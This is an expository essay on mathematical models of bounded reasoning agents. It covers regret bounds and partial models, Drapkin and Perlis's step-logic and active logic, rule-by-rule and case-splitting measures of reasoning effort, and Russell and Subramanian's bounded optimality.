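regret ≤ √(T × ln N / 2)

The proof follows the total weight of the predictors. It starts at N. If the best predictor makes L errors, the total is at least e^−ηL at the end, because that predictor alone still has this much weight. In a round where the learner has a probability q of making an error, the total weight falls by a factor of 1 − q(1 − e^−η), which by a standard inequality is at most e^(−ηq + η²/8). Let Q be the sum of these probabilities over all the rounds, which is the learner's expected number of errors. Combining the two limits on the final weight and taking logarithms gives:

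Q − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

Raising η shrinks the first term and increases the second. The bound is lowest when the two terms are equal. For 1,024 predictors and 10,000 rounds, this happens at η ≈ 0.074, where each term is about 93, so the regret is at most about 186.

If the best predictor makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected number of errors is at most 1,186. In a randomly chosen round, its chance of an error is at most 1.9 percentage points higher than the best predictor's. If one predictor were perfect, the halving algorithm would make at most ten errors in total, so the guarantee is much weaker without a perfect predictor. Low regret also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the best predictor is right only half the time, a learner with low regret may do no better than tossing a coin.

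### Regret bounds and partial models

Regret bounds are central to the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's programme for building a mathematical theory of agents. Its eventual uses, according to Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, include analysing the threats from unaligned AI and proving that alignment methods work under clearly defined assumptions. Regret bounds suit these uses because they compare an agent's performance after T rounds with a stated standard, under explicit assumptions.

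Assumptions that could be true are hard to find. Many regret bounds for decision-making require *realizability*, meaning that one of the agent's models describes its environment exactly. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that this is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because the world is far more computationally complex than the agent. They instead use models that need not describe the whole world. A self-driving car, for example, might have a good model of how cars move but not of what other drivers will do. For each action, such a model specifies a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes. The actual distribution in each round can be any member of this set and can depend on everything that has happened so far.

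Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best reward the agent could guarantee if it knew the true model. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 and, according to the true model, one action yields at least 0.7 on average, whatever nature does. An agent whose regret over T rounds is at most R then earns an expected total of at least 0.7T − R. Regret in unpredictable environments is more often measured against the best choice in hindsight, but Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier theorem that, in some environments of this type, regret against that standard grows exponentially with the number of decisions in an episode.

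Their method learns from a prediction market, an idea that they took partly from logical induction. Each model has a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. If a model is true, its bettor reliably profits whenever the market's predictions are far from everything the model allows. But it can never own more than all the wealth, so this can't go on forever. With |H| models, the total inaccuracy over T rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than:

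ln(2|H|/δ)

For 1,024 models and δ = 1%, this cap is about 12.2. Each round's inaccuracy is a squared distance between 0 and 1, so it can reach 0.1 in at most 122 rounds. As with the halving algorithm, the cap grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

Accurate predictions in this sense are not enough for good decisions. If a true model implies that an action yields a reward of at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with it even if the action always yields 0.8. An agent that trusted this forecast would keep overestimating the reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits when the market overestimates rewards. This bettor limits the total overestimate to at most a constant times √T.

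The resulting regret also grows roughly as √T in the two settings they study in detail. In one of them, where the agent repeatedly plays through an episode of several decisions, the best previous bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, ignoring other factors, the new bound would be 1,000 and the old one 10,000. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve √T. The bound is in terms of episodes, so it doesn't limit how much computation the agent needs before acting in the first one.

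Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* shows that partial models can also make errors much harder to avoid. A prediction in this setting is a set of possible outcomes, and it counts as an error if it leaves out what actually happens or includes something the true model rules out. One of the paper's examples amounts to a row of lamps. One lamp is always on, but the learner doesn't know which, and each of the others may be on or off whenever we look. With 1,024 lamps there are 1,024 models, and the best possible cap on errors is 1,023 rather than ten.

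The learner can achieve this cap by predicting "on" for each lamp until it sees that lamp off, which leads to at most one error for each of the 1,023 ordinary lamps. It can't do better because each such error rules out only one model. If it cautiously predicts "on or off" instead, it makes an error every time it does so for the lamp that is always on, but never finds out because it only sees that the lamp is on. With the halving algorithm, a learner that has counted ten errors can conclude that it will make no more, but this use of a cap requires the learner to see all its errors. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), which studies questions with several right answers, defines separate mistake bounds for learners that find out whether they were wrong and learners that don't.

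Kosoy proves that, for every set of partial models, the best achievable number of errors over N rounds either stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N. With ordinary models, only the first and last are possible. When the number grows roughly as √N, the chance of an error in a randomly chosen round tends to zero, although the total number of errors has no limit.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working agent that uses partial models. The agent works out the lowest expected reward of each action under the possibilities it considers, then chooses the action whose lowest expected reward is highest. They report that its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards but don't plan for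 the worst case. Scoring both kinds of agent on the worst case therefore favours theirs. The tests also cover only problems in which the agent's actions don't change the situations it faces later, so they give early evidence that such agents can be built but don't test the regret bounds for longer tasks.

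## Step-logic: a full account of a reasoner at every step

A cap on errors does not establish which conclusions a system has at step 500. For some reasoners, though, we can write down a theory that settles this for every sentence and every step. The chain prover needs only one axiom:

The prover has Pj at step i if and only if j ≤ i.

With enough arithmetic to compare two numbers, we can prove from this that at step 5 the prover has P5 but not P6. For the delayed prover, the condition becomes "j = 0 or i ≥ j + 1,000,000".

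This axiom belongs to a theory about the prover, while the prover's own theory is about dominoes. *Step-logic*, which Drapkin and Perlis proposed in 1986, always uses two such theories. The agent's theory contains the sentences and rules that the agent reasons with, and the scientist's theory describes what the agent has concluded at each step.

The scientist's theory can be consistent even when the agent's theory is not. Suppose an agent has both "it is raining" and "it is not raining" at step 5. The agent's theory is then inconsistent, but the scientist's theory only has to state that the agent has each sentence at step 5, and those two statements don't contradict each other.

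Let K(i, α) mean that the agent has the sentence α at step i. The scientist's theory is *analytically complete* if, for every step i and every sentence α of the agent's language, it proves either K(i, α) or its negation, ¬K(i, α). The theory can be analytically complete even if the agent reasons poorly. For an agent that never concludes anything, a single axiom is enough: "the agent has no sentences at any step".

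### The propositional agent

Drapkin and Perlis proved analytic completeness for their simplest pair, SL0. The agent in SL0 uses propositional logic. Its sentences consist of letters P0, P1, P2 and so on, which now stand for any propositions, and two connectives, ¬ and → ("if … then"). Its axioms are all the sentences of these three forms:

- β → (γ → β)
- (β → (γ → δ)) → ((β → γ) → (β → δ))
- (¬γ → ¬β) → ((¬γ → β) → γ)

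Any sentences can take the places of β, γ and δ, so there are infinitely many axioms. All of them are *tautologies*, meaning they are true no matter which letters are true. With modus ponens, they are enough to prove every tautology.

An agent that started with all its axioms would have an infinite set of sentences at once. Drapkin and Perlis therefore feed the axioms in gradually. An axiom enters at step i if it has at most i connectives and uses only the first i letters. The agent also applies modus ponens at every step and never drops a sentence. So it has α at step i if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

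- α is an axiom with at most i connectives that uses only the first i letters.
- For some β, the agent had both β and β → α at earlier steps.

Without the "only if", we would know only that modus ponens adds sentences. We could then prove that the agent has certain sentences, but never that it lacks one, because the sentence might have been added some other way.

The shortest axioms have two connectives, so the agent has nothing at steps 0 and 1. At step 2 it has four sentences:

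P0 → (P0 → P0)
P0 → (P1 → P0)
P1 → (P0 → P1)
P1 → (P1 → P1)

Modus ponens produces nothing from these, because it would need P0 or P1 by itself.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, describe SL0 with a slightly slower schedule than the 1986 one. (Elgot-Drapkin is the Drapkin of the earlier papers.) An axiom enters at step i if its number of connectives and its highest letter index are both less than i. They call a sentence that the agent has at step i an *i-theorem*. Their example is P0 → (P0 → P0), which has two connectives and a highest index of 0, so it is a 3-theorem but not a 2-theorem. On the 1986 schedule it is already a 2-theorem. The two agents eventually prove the same sentences, and either schedule would do for the theory, but whether the SL0 agent has this sentence at step 2 depends on which schedule we choose.

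### From a finite list to a complete theory

The main step in the proof of analytic completeness is the *Boundedness Lemma*. For each step i from 2 onwards, there is a finite list of sentences α_1, …, α_n for which the scientist's theory proves:

For every α, K(i, α) if and only if α = α_1 or … or α = α_n.

The list is finite because only finitely many sentences have at most i connectives and use only the first i letters, and modus ponens adds only finitely many conclusions to a finite list. An induction on i then shows that the theory can prove each list complete.

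For any sentence α and step i, the theory proves K(i, α) if α is on the list for step i. If α is not on the list, the theory must prove that α differs from every sentence that is. Drapkin and Perlis include axioms for this, such as "no letter is an implication" and "two implications are the same only if their parts are the same".

For example, the theory proves that the agent lacks P0 → P1 at step 2 by showing that this sentence differs from all four on the list. If P0 → P1 were the same sentence as P0 → (P0 → P0), then P1 would be the same as P0 → P0, but no letter is an implication. Similar arguments rule out the other three. The same method works for every sentence and step, which proves the theorem.

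Analytic completeness is a weaker property than its name suggests. If a program can compute an agent's finite set of sentences at each step, we can check whether α is in the set at step i by running the program. A theory with basic arithmetic can prove the outcome of any finished computation, so we should expect an analytically complete theory for any agent of this kind. Drapkin and Perlis present the theorem as a guarantee that they have fully specified an agent without having to build it. This guarantee is useful because an instruction such as "draw some valid inference" would not fully specify an agent.

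The scientist's theory also proves some things that no run of the agent could establish. For example, a theorem of SL0 is that every sentence the agent ever proves is a tautology, so the agent never proves a letter on its own, such as P0.

If an agent uses predicate logic and adds finitely many sentences at each step, we can still find out whether it has α at step i by running it for i steps. But no program can find out in every case whether the agent will ever have α, as Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936.

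### Twenty trillion sentences by step 10

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis report that their implementation of SL0 on an IBM PC-AT slowed down severely because so many theorems accumulated "at a very early step". We can see why by counting. On the 1986 schedule, the agent has 4 sentences at step 2, 45 at step 3, 896 at step 4, 25,525 at step 5 and more than a million at step 6. Most are of little use because they have the form Pj → (γ → Pj), where Pj is any available letter and γ is an arbitrary sentence.

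Meanwhile, the agent takes until step 10 to prove P0 → P0. The quickest proof uses this axiom of the second form:

(P0 → ((P0 → P0) → P0)) → ((P0 → (P0 → P0)) → (P0 → P0))

It has eight connectives, so it enters at step 8. The agent already has P0 → ((P0 → P0) → P0), which entered at step 3, so at step 9 modus ponens gives:

(P0 → (P0 → P0)) → (P0 → P0)

The agent has had P0 → (P0 → P0) since step 2, so at step 10 it derives P0 → P0. By then it also has more than 20 trillion other sentences.

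An earlier program, which inspired step-logic, avoided this problem by keeping only a few sentences in short-term memory and retrieving others from long-term memory when something in short-term memory called for them (Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis, 1991, *Memory, Reason, and Time*). The smallest short-term memory that worked well across several kinds of task held eight sentences, and larger ones brought no advantage. Step-logic requires the agent's set of sentences to be finite, but it doesn't require the set to be small. Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis acknowledge that their formal work had so far concentrated on time and not on memory.

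### An agent that knows the time

Drapkin and Perlis planned eight pairs of theories, which differ in whether the agent can refer to its own beliefs, know the time and retract conclusions. They range from SL0, whose agent can do none of these, to SL7, whose agent can do all three. By 1990 they had studied only two of the sixteen theories in detail, the scientist's theory of SL0 and the agent's theory of SL7.

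The SL7 agent uses predicate logic, and its language includes K. So the agent itself can use K(5, α) to express that it had α at step 5. Now(i) means that the current step is i, and Contra(i, α, ¬α) means that the agent had both α and ¬α at step i. The agent starts with no sentences at step 0. It receives *observations* at particular steps, which include any axioms we want to give it. Seven rules then determine what it has at step i + 1:

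1. *Clock:* add Now(i + 1).
2. *Observation:* add every observation for step i + 1.
3. *Modus ponens:* if the agent has α and α → β at step i, add β.
4. *Extended modus ponens:* if the agent has "for all x, if Fx and Gx then Hx" at step i, and also has Fa and Ga, add Ha. The rule allows any number of conditions.
5. *Negative introspection:* if α occurs inside a sentence that the agent has at step i, but the agent does not have α itself, add ¬K(i, α).
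6. *Contradiction:* if the agent has α and ¬α at step i, add Contra(i, α, ¬α).
7. *Inheritance:* keep every sentence from step i, except for Now(i) and any α and ¬α for which the agent has Contra(i − 1, α, ¬α).

The agent retracts a sentence by not copying it to the next step. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a final set of conclusions that contained a contradiction would contain every sentence. The SL7 agent draws only a finite number of conclusions per step, so it has time to detect a contradiction and respond before it draws many conclusions from the contradiction.

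By the fifth rule, the agent can find out only at step 6 which sentences it lacked at step 5. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis give two reasons for this lag. If the agent added ¬K(5, α) at step 5, it would change the set it was describing, because it would then have a sentence that it lacked when it looked. There are also infinitely many sentences that the agent lacks at any step, so a full record of them would not fit in a finite set. The rule therefore covers only sentences that occur inside ones the agent already has ("You can't know you don't know something, if you never heard of it"), and it checks for them in the completed set from the previous step.

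### The Brother problem

The computer scientist Robert Moore gave the example of someone who reasons, "If I had a brother, I would know it. I don't know that I have one, so I don't." Let B be "I have a brother". Because of the lag, the SL7 agent needs an axiom that refers to the previous step:

For all x, if Now(x) and ¬K(x − 1, B), then ¬B.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis ran three versions of the problem on a computer. In each, the agent also has the sentence S → B, where S could be "my parents have two sons". If it has no other information, it concludes ¬B two steps later. If it has B from the start, it never concludes ¬B. In the third version it has S, so it can prove B, but has not yet done so when it checks. If the agent receives everything at step 1, the main changes are:

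| Step | New sentences | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Now(1), S, S → B, the brother axiom | Clock and observations |
| 2 | Now(2), B, ¬K(1, B) | Modus ponens gives B, and introspection shows that B was missing at step 1 |
| 3 | Now(3), ¬B | The brother axiom applies to Now(2) and ¬K(1, B) |
| 4 | Now(4), Contra(3, B, ¬B) | The agent had both B and ¬B at step 3 |
| 5 | Now(5), B, Contra(4, B, ¬B) | The agent does not inherit B or ¬B, but modus ponens gives B again |

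The agent cannot derive ¬B again at step 5, because that would require ¬K(3, B), but it had B at step 3. From then on it has B without ¬B.

A longer proof of B would keep the agent wrong for longer. Suppose ten conditionals, rather than one, lead from S to B. The agent then has ¬B but not B from step 3 to step 10, both B and ¬B at steps 11 and 12, and B but not ¬B from step 13. Because it changes its mind without receiving any observations after step 1, a report of what it believes about a brother has to specify the step.

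The wording of the axiom matters too. In ordinary logic, this version is equivalent to the original:

For all x, if Now(x), then (if ¬K(x − 1, B), then ¬B).

But in the third version of the problem, the agent derives "if ¬K(1, B), then ¬B" at step 3. This sentence no longer refers to the current time, so the agent keeps it. It also keeps ¬K(1, B), which remains true. It therefore derives ¬B at every step from step 4 onwards. It also keeps deriving B from S and S → B, so the contradiction never goes away. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call this the problem of the "dangling time parameter", and had no general solution.

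### When contradictions go away

To describe recovery from contradictions, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis return to an eventual guarantee. They call an agent *self-stabilizing* if, whenever its observations stop after a finite number of steps, its sentences eventually become and remain consistent:

∃N ∀n > N: the agent's set of sentences at step n is consistent

Like other eventual guarantees, this one puts no limit on N. In the third Brother problem, we know N because the last inconsistent step is step 4.

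The seven rules do not make every SL7 agent self-stabilizing. An agent that receives S, S → B, R and R → ¬B at step 1, and nothing afterwards, derives both B and ¬B at every later step. It notices the contradiction but never removes any of the four sentences that cause it. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis recognise that such an agent has to investigate the sources of the contradiction. They conjecture that there is a "powerful and natural" class of self-stabilizing step-logics. The conjecture would be trivial without those two adjectives, because an agent that forgets everything except the time is also self-stabilizing.

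Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis prove that an SL7 agent is consistent at every step if all its observations are logically valid and none of them mentions Now. The proof is by induction: if the agent's sentences at one step have a model (an interpretation that makes them all true), the rules ensure that its sentences at the next step have one too. But logically valid observations contain no information about the world. With no observations, the agent's only sentence at step i is Now(i). The theorem doesn't apply to the Brother problem, because the brother axiom mentions Now and is not logically valid, so they have to examine the three versions separately.

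The 1990 paper also doesn't prove analytic completeness for SL7. Its definition of the scientist's theory requires a proof of K(i, α) exactly when the agent has α at step i, but doesn't require a proof of ¬K(i, α) when the agent lacks α. Since the rules are deterministic and produce finite sets, a complete theory should exist whenever a program can compute the observations. That theory would determine which sentences the agent has at each step, but not always whether they are consistent, because no program can decide consistency for every finite set of sentences in predicate logic.

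### The three wise men

*Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* (Elgot-Drapkin, 1991) applied step-logic to the king's puzzle about the cards because earlier formal treatments had left out the time the men spend reasoning. *Active Logics*, a survey by Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues from about 1999, sets out a 17-step solution. The agent is the man at the front. He knows the time and can refer to beliefs, but doesn't need to retract any, so this is an SL5 theory. All three men know that at least one card is white. They are honest, equally able and equally fast, and each announces his colour one step after working it out.

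If the front and middle men both had black cards, the man at the back would know this at step 1, work out at step 2 that his own card was white, and announce it at step 3. The front man hears nothing, but because introspection lags, he only establishes at step 6 that there was no announcement at step 3. By step 10 he has worked out that the middle man knew at step 7 that the two cards were not both black.

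The middle man would then have known at step 8 that if the front man's card was black, his own was white. So if he had seen a black card, he would have known his own colour at step 9 and announced it at step 10. At step 13 the front man establishes that the middle man made no such announcement. He reasons backwards from this and concludes at step 17 that his own card is white.

This solution depends on the front man knowing exactly how fast the others think. If the man at the back were like the delayed prover, his silence at step 3 would be no evidence about the cards, and the front man could reach a false conclusion. Some of the reasoning is also built into the axioms. Under one axiom, the middle man already knows that if the two cards are not both black and the front man's is black, then his own is white. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues concede that this is perhaps too much information, since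 he should be able to deduce some of it.

### Active logic

Step-logic later became *active logic*, as its developers applied it to more problems, including planning to meet a deadline, coordinating with other agents without communication, and changing the meanings of words in the middle of an argument. RABIT, a program loosely based on active logic, returned to separate short-term and long-term memories and could handle inconsistent knowledge bases with tens of thousands of entries.

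A satisfactory semantics for active logic, meaning an account of what makes its sentences true, was harder to provide. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis had used a *step-model*, a sequence of ordinary models, one for each step, each making true all the sentences the agent has at that step. But an inconsistent set of sentences has no model, so the third Brother problem, in which the agent has both B and ¬B at steps 3 and 4, has no step-model.

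In *Thinking takes time*, Nirkhe, Kraus and Perlis (1995) developed a version of active logic in which each step of reasoning takes time. They based it on modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, and gave it a sound and complete characterisation. Completeness here has its usual meaning, that the logic proves everything true in all its models. It does not guarantee that we can prove whether a particular agent has a given sentence at a given step. According to *Active Logics*, the group's modal semantics came closer to describing beliefs that develop over time, but still gave agents many beliefs before they could have reached them.

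Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues wanted to build an agent that could get through a whole day of ordinary problems. In their example, an agent called Agenta arranges to paint a barn with a friend. She finds a bridge closed, estimates how long the same closure will delay her friend, and changes her plans as she learns more. The researchers reported that active logics had solved most of the story's technical problems separately, but they had not yet combined the solutions in a single system.

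## What counts as one step

The scientist's theory in step-logic determines which sentences an agent has at step 3, but how much the agent can do in three steps depends on what counts as a step. Suppose an agent knows eight separate facts and has one rule, which joins any two of its sentences with "and". It needs to produce a single sentence containing all eight facts. If it applies the rule once per step, this takes seven steps, because each step reduces the number of separate pieces by one. If it makes every possible inference at each step, as in step-logic, this takes three steps, with pairs at step 1, groups of four at step 2 and all eight facts at step 3. So "the agent has the full conjunction by step 3" is true only on the second definition of a step.

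The first agent needed only seven inferences, but the second does far more work per step. It also joins the facts in every other order and joins sentences to themselves, so by step 3 it has almost 27 million sentences.

### One rule at a time

In *Rule-based and Resource-bounded*, Jago defines a step as the firing of one rule. The agent has a fixed program of "if … then" rules. In each cycle, it finds the rules whose conditions it believes and whose conclusions it doesn't yet believe, picks one, and adds that rule's conclusion to its beliefs. It never drops a belief, so after n cycles it has exactly n new beliefs, unless it has run out of rules to fire.

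In Jago's example, a shop's program has two rules. Anyone who spends more than $1,000 is a premium customer, and premium customers get 10% off every product. The agent believes that Jones has spent more than $1,000 and that the shop sells iBooks and sunglasses. In the first cycle, it can only conclude that Jones is a premium customer. In the second, it can add either his iBook discount or his sunglasses discount, and in the third it adds the other. Jago writes ◇ for "after some choice of rule" and □ for "after every choice of rule". If D is the belief in the iBook discount, then at the start:

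◇◇D is true.
□□D is false.
□□□D is true.

The agent cannot have D after one cycle, *can* have it within two, and *must* have it within three. If all available rules fired at once, it would have both discounts after two cycles.

Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and colleagues earlier developed Timed Reasoning Logic, which can model different strategies for choosing rules. Once we fix a strategy, the current state determines the next state. Jago points out that that logic therefore cannot distinguish what an agent can derive in a given number of steps from what it must derive. Jago's logic can, because it leaves the choice of rule open. Jago also proves that the choice affects only the timing. If two series of choices lead to different beliefs, the agent can always continue from each to reach the same beliefs.

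For a fixed program, we can decide whether a claim of this kind is true in some possible state of the agent. Jago proves that this problem is NP-complete, so we can check a proposed example quickly, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. If the program is part of the input, some method still uses at most polynomial memory, though it may take much longer to run.

The amount of computing in one cycle varies, because the agent has to compare its rules with its beliefs before it can fire a rule. If it checks the rules one by one, a program with a million rules can take far longer per cycle than a program with two. A bound of three cycles doesn't reflect this difference.

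The ◇ in Jago's logic does not record which rule the agent used. Solaki's *Rule-based Reasoners in Epistemic Logic* gives every rule application its own label. For example, suppose an agent knows "not not A" and "if A then B". It can remove the double negation to get A, use modus ponens to get B, and then join the two. After the first two applications it knows A and B only separately, and after the third it knows "A and B". It has to remove the double negation first because modus ponens needs A. Solaki proves that the logic's axioms are sound and complete, but proves nothing about decidability or running time.

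Counting three steps treats the three rules as equally hard, but psychological experiments suggest that people find some rules harder than others. Solaki therefore proposes giving each rule a weight and the agent a capacity, which shrinks by a rule's weight each time the agent applies it. With weights of 1, 2 and 2 and a capacity of 4, the agent in the example would stop after modus ponens.

### Levels of case analysis

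Some long chains of reasoning are easy. If we know that domino 0 falls and that each domino topples the next, we can see that domino 1,000,000 falls without a million separate thoughts. *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* (Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2004) therefore counts how many times a reasoner has to split a problem into cases, rather than how many links the chain has.

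Their reasoner stores *clauses*, which are simple sentences, or negations of simple sentences, joined by "or". For example, "if A then B" becomes "not A or B". If the reasoner has a clause and knows that one of its parts is false, it can delete that part. Repeating this until nothing changes is *unit propagation*. The levels of belief are then as follows:

- A clause is at level 0 if unit propagation produces it, or produces a shorter clause that implies it.
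- A conclusion is at level k if the reasoner has a stored clause such that, whichever part of the clause it assumes, the conclusion is at level k − 1.

More complex sentences can also belong to a level because their parts do. For example, "A and B" belongs to any level that contains both A and B.

In one of their examples, everyone is compatible with Ann or Bob, Bob is not compatible with Fred, and Carol is compatible with Eve or Fred. The conclusion that Fred is compatible with Ann is at level 0, because we only have to delete Bob from "Ann or Bob". The conclusion that at least two people are compatible with Carol is at level 2 but not level 1, because we have to split "Ann or Bob" and then "Eve or Fred", and we find two people in each of the four cases.

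If the reasoner's knowledge base has size n and the question has size l, then in propositional logic we can find out whether the answer is at level k in time proportional to at most:

(l × n)^(k+1)

For l = 10 and n = 1,000, this is 10,000 at level 0, 100 million at level 1 and 1 trillion at level 2. Liu and colleagues give a puzzle of eight clauses whose solution is at level 8 but not level 7. They also prove that the question is decidable in predicate logic for knowledge bases of a certain form. *Tractable Reasoning in First-Order Knowledge Bases with Disjunctive Information* describes a method for showing that the question is also tractable when the formulas use a limited number of variables.

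A conclusion's level can change if the reasoner stores an intermediate result. Suppose it has these four clauses:

x or p
not x or p
y or not p or q
not y or not p or q

If a reasoner needs one split to get p and another to get from p to q, then q is at level 2. Once the reasoner has worked out p and stored it, q moves to level 1. Storing p changes the level of q without changing what follows logically from the reasoner's information, so we have to specify what the reasoner has stored before we can say how much effort q takes.

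Klassen (2015), in *Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics*, discusses another way the level depends on how we write the information down. Suppose the weather will be either hot and wet or cold and dry. If we use one letter for "hot and wet" and another for "cold and dry", a reasoner can believe this at level 0 without knowing which it will be. If we use four letters, one for each word, a reasoner that believes the same forecast at level 0 must also believe one of the two alternatives. Klassen's logic avoids this by storing sets of partial descriptions of the world instead of clauses. It splits on whether a letter is true or false. For example, q follows from "if p then q" and "if not p then q" at level 1 but not at level 0. Klassen proves that, for a fixed level, the calculation takes polynomial time if the stored sentences are lists of alternatives such as "hot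 and wet, or cold and dry". Converting a sentence to this form can take exponential time, but this may not matter if the knowledge base consists of many short sentences.

Klassen tests the idea of effort on Sudoku, using 2006 experiments by Lynce and Ouaknine, who wrote the rules of the game as clauses in two ways. The longer version only added clauses that already followed from the shorter one, such as that each cell contains at most one number. On a large set of puzzles that started with 17 numbers filled in, unit propagation alone solved about half with the longer version and none with the shorter one. So the solution to a puzzle can be at level 0 or above it depending on whether we include redundant clauses. Level 0 is also a poor measure of human effort here, since even an easy Sudoku takes people noticeable time. Klassen suggests that unit propagation is too powerful because it requires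 a reasoner to remember everything it has worked out so far.

These units have no fixed conversion rate. For three tasks, the table compares a reasoner that uses levels with an agent whose only rules are modus ponens and joining two sentences with "and".

| Task | One rule per step | All rules at once | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join eight facts | 7 steps | 3 steps | 0 |
| Get from domino 0 to domino 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | 0 |
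| Get q from "if p then q" and "if not p then q" | Never | Never | 1 |

The third task is the hardest of the three by level, although it involves only two short sentences. The agent with two rules can't do it at all, because it has neither p nor "not p" and can't reason by cases.

### Machine steps

We could try to avoid these choices by counting the steps of the computer that runs the reasoner. The usual mathematical model of a computer is a Turing machine, which has one or more tapes divided into cells. In each step, it reads the current cell of each tape, writes a symbol there, and moves at most one cell left or right. This definition is exact, but it doesn't limit how many different symbols the machine can use.

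In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this freedom to prove the *linear speed-up theorem*. If a machine with several tapes answers a yes-or-no question, then we can build another machine that answers the same question and takes any fraction we like of the original time, apart from the time it needs to read the input. The new machine packs m of the old cells into one cell by using a separate symbol for every possible combination. In m steps, the old machine can only reach its current block of m cells and one of the neighbouring blocks. The new machine reads these blocks, looks up what the old machine would have done, and updates the tape. In a standard version of the proof, this takes at most six steps. So if the old machine takes T steps on an input of n symbols, the new one takes at most about:

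n + 2 + 6T/m

Suppose T is a million, n is 1,000 and m is 60. The new machine needs only about 101,000 steps. But if the old machine used three symbols (0, 1 and blank), the new one needs 3^60, or about 4 × 10^28. Real hardware is unlikely to recognise one of that many symbols as quickly as one of three. The new machine takes fewer steps because it does more in each, like the agent that joins all its facts at once.

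Changing the type of machine can have a larger effect. A one-tape machine can simulate a machine with several tapes by writing the contents of all the tapes next to each other and marking the current cells. But it may have to sweep across everything written so far to simulate a single step. After T steps, the multi-tape machine has used at most about T cells on each tape, so the simulation takes up to roughly T² steps, and a million steps could become a trillion. For some tasks, no one-tape machine can do substantially better. A two-tape machine can do the simulation in roughly T × log T steps, using a method that Hennie and Stearns published in 1966.

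### What we lose by ignoring constants

Theorists usually want results that don't depend on such details, so they ignore constant factors. An algorithm's running time is O(n²) if:

There are numbers c and N such that, for every input of size n ≥ N, the algorithm takes at most c × n² steps.

An algorithm's running time is O(n²) if there are constants c and N such that it takes at most c × n² steps on every input of size n ≥ N. Here n is the size of the input, not the number of a step. Like an eventual guarantee, this definition doesn't limit how large c and N can be. An algorithm that takes n² steps and one that takes 10^30 × n² steps both satisfy it. The first algorithm would still run in O(n²) time if it waited a trillion years on every input of up to a million symbols. Similarly, a logical inductor can have any prices for a finite number of days.

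Theorists who want results that hold for different types of machine often ignore the difference between one polynomial running time and another, because the usual machine models can simulate each other with at most a polynomial slowdown. The definition of an efficient trader in logical induction likewise allows any polynomial running time.

If we name the machine and give actual values for c and N, we get a definite bound for every input of size N or more, but it applies only to that machine. A bound for another machine requires a separate calculation of the overhead.

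### The best program for a machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines rational behaviour for both approaches. It starts from the observation that much work on rational agents in artificial intelligence only requires a program to find the right action eventually. A chess program can meet this standard even if it takes 10^50 times too long to choose a move.

A machine, or *architecture*, M is defined by what it does in one time step. It runs the program briefly, updates the program's internal state, and produces an action, which may be to do nothing if the program hasn't finished computing. A pattern of behaviour is *feasible* on M if some program for M produces every action on time. Feasibility is a much stronger requirement than computability, which sets no deadline.

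Let V(l, M, E) be the expected value of what happens when machine M runs program l in a set of environments E. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that M can run has a higher V. A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory has 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which, but the definition requires only behaviour that the machine can produce.

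In simpler cases, Russell and Subramanian can identify the best program. One example is a machine that sorts letters by reading the addresses. They prove that if each letter has a fixed deadline, and programs can be built only by running ready-made procedures one after another, it is optimal to run only the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each moment of thinking carries a fixed penalty instead, it is optimal to run the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting its total penalty.

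For example, suppose a quick procedure reads 80% of addresses correctly and takes 3 milliseconds, a slow one reads 95% correctly and takes 5, and the deadline is 4. Only the quick procedure meets the deadline, so it is bounded optimal. On a processor twice as fast, the slow procedure takes 2.5 milliseconds, so it is bounded optimal instead. This definition therefore depends on the constant factors that theorists usually ignore.

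Russell and Subramanian also propose a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Let kM be a machine like M but k times as fast, and let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on M in any environment of complexity n. Then l is asymptotically bounded optimal if:

There are numbers k and N such that, for every program l′ and every n > N, V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

In other words, on a machine faster by a fixed factor, the program would do at least as well as any rival on the original machine, once the problems are complex enough. This standard is easier to meet, and it doesn't require a designer to get every constant factor right. If a poor compiler makes the program three times slower, the program still meets the standard with 3k in place of k. Russell and Subramanian also construct programs that meet it for any deadline or any penalty for delay, so designers can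 use them as parts of larger systems. By contrast, a program that is bounded optimal for one deadline may be a bad choice for another, as the letter sorter shows.

But asymptotic bounded optimality doesn't distinguish our two provers. Let task n be to have Pn by time n, with value 1 for success and 0 for failure. On a machine that takes one step per unit of time, the chain prover succeeds at every task, while the delayed prover fails at every task except task 0 because it gets to Pn a million steps late. On a machine twice as fast, the delayed prover has taken 2n steps by time n. It needs n + 1,000,000 steps to reach Pn, so it succeeds whenever n is at least a million. It is therefore asymptotically bounded optimal, with k = 2 and N = 1,000,000.

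A proof is more informative if it includes the values of k and N. If k is 2 and N is 10, doubling the processor's speed is enough for all but the simplest tasks. If k is a million, the program may be useless on any machine we could build.

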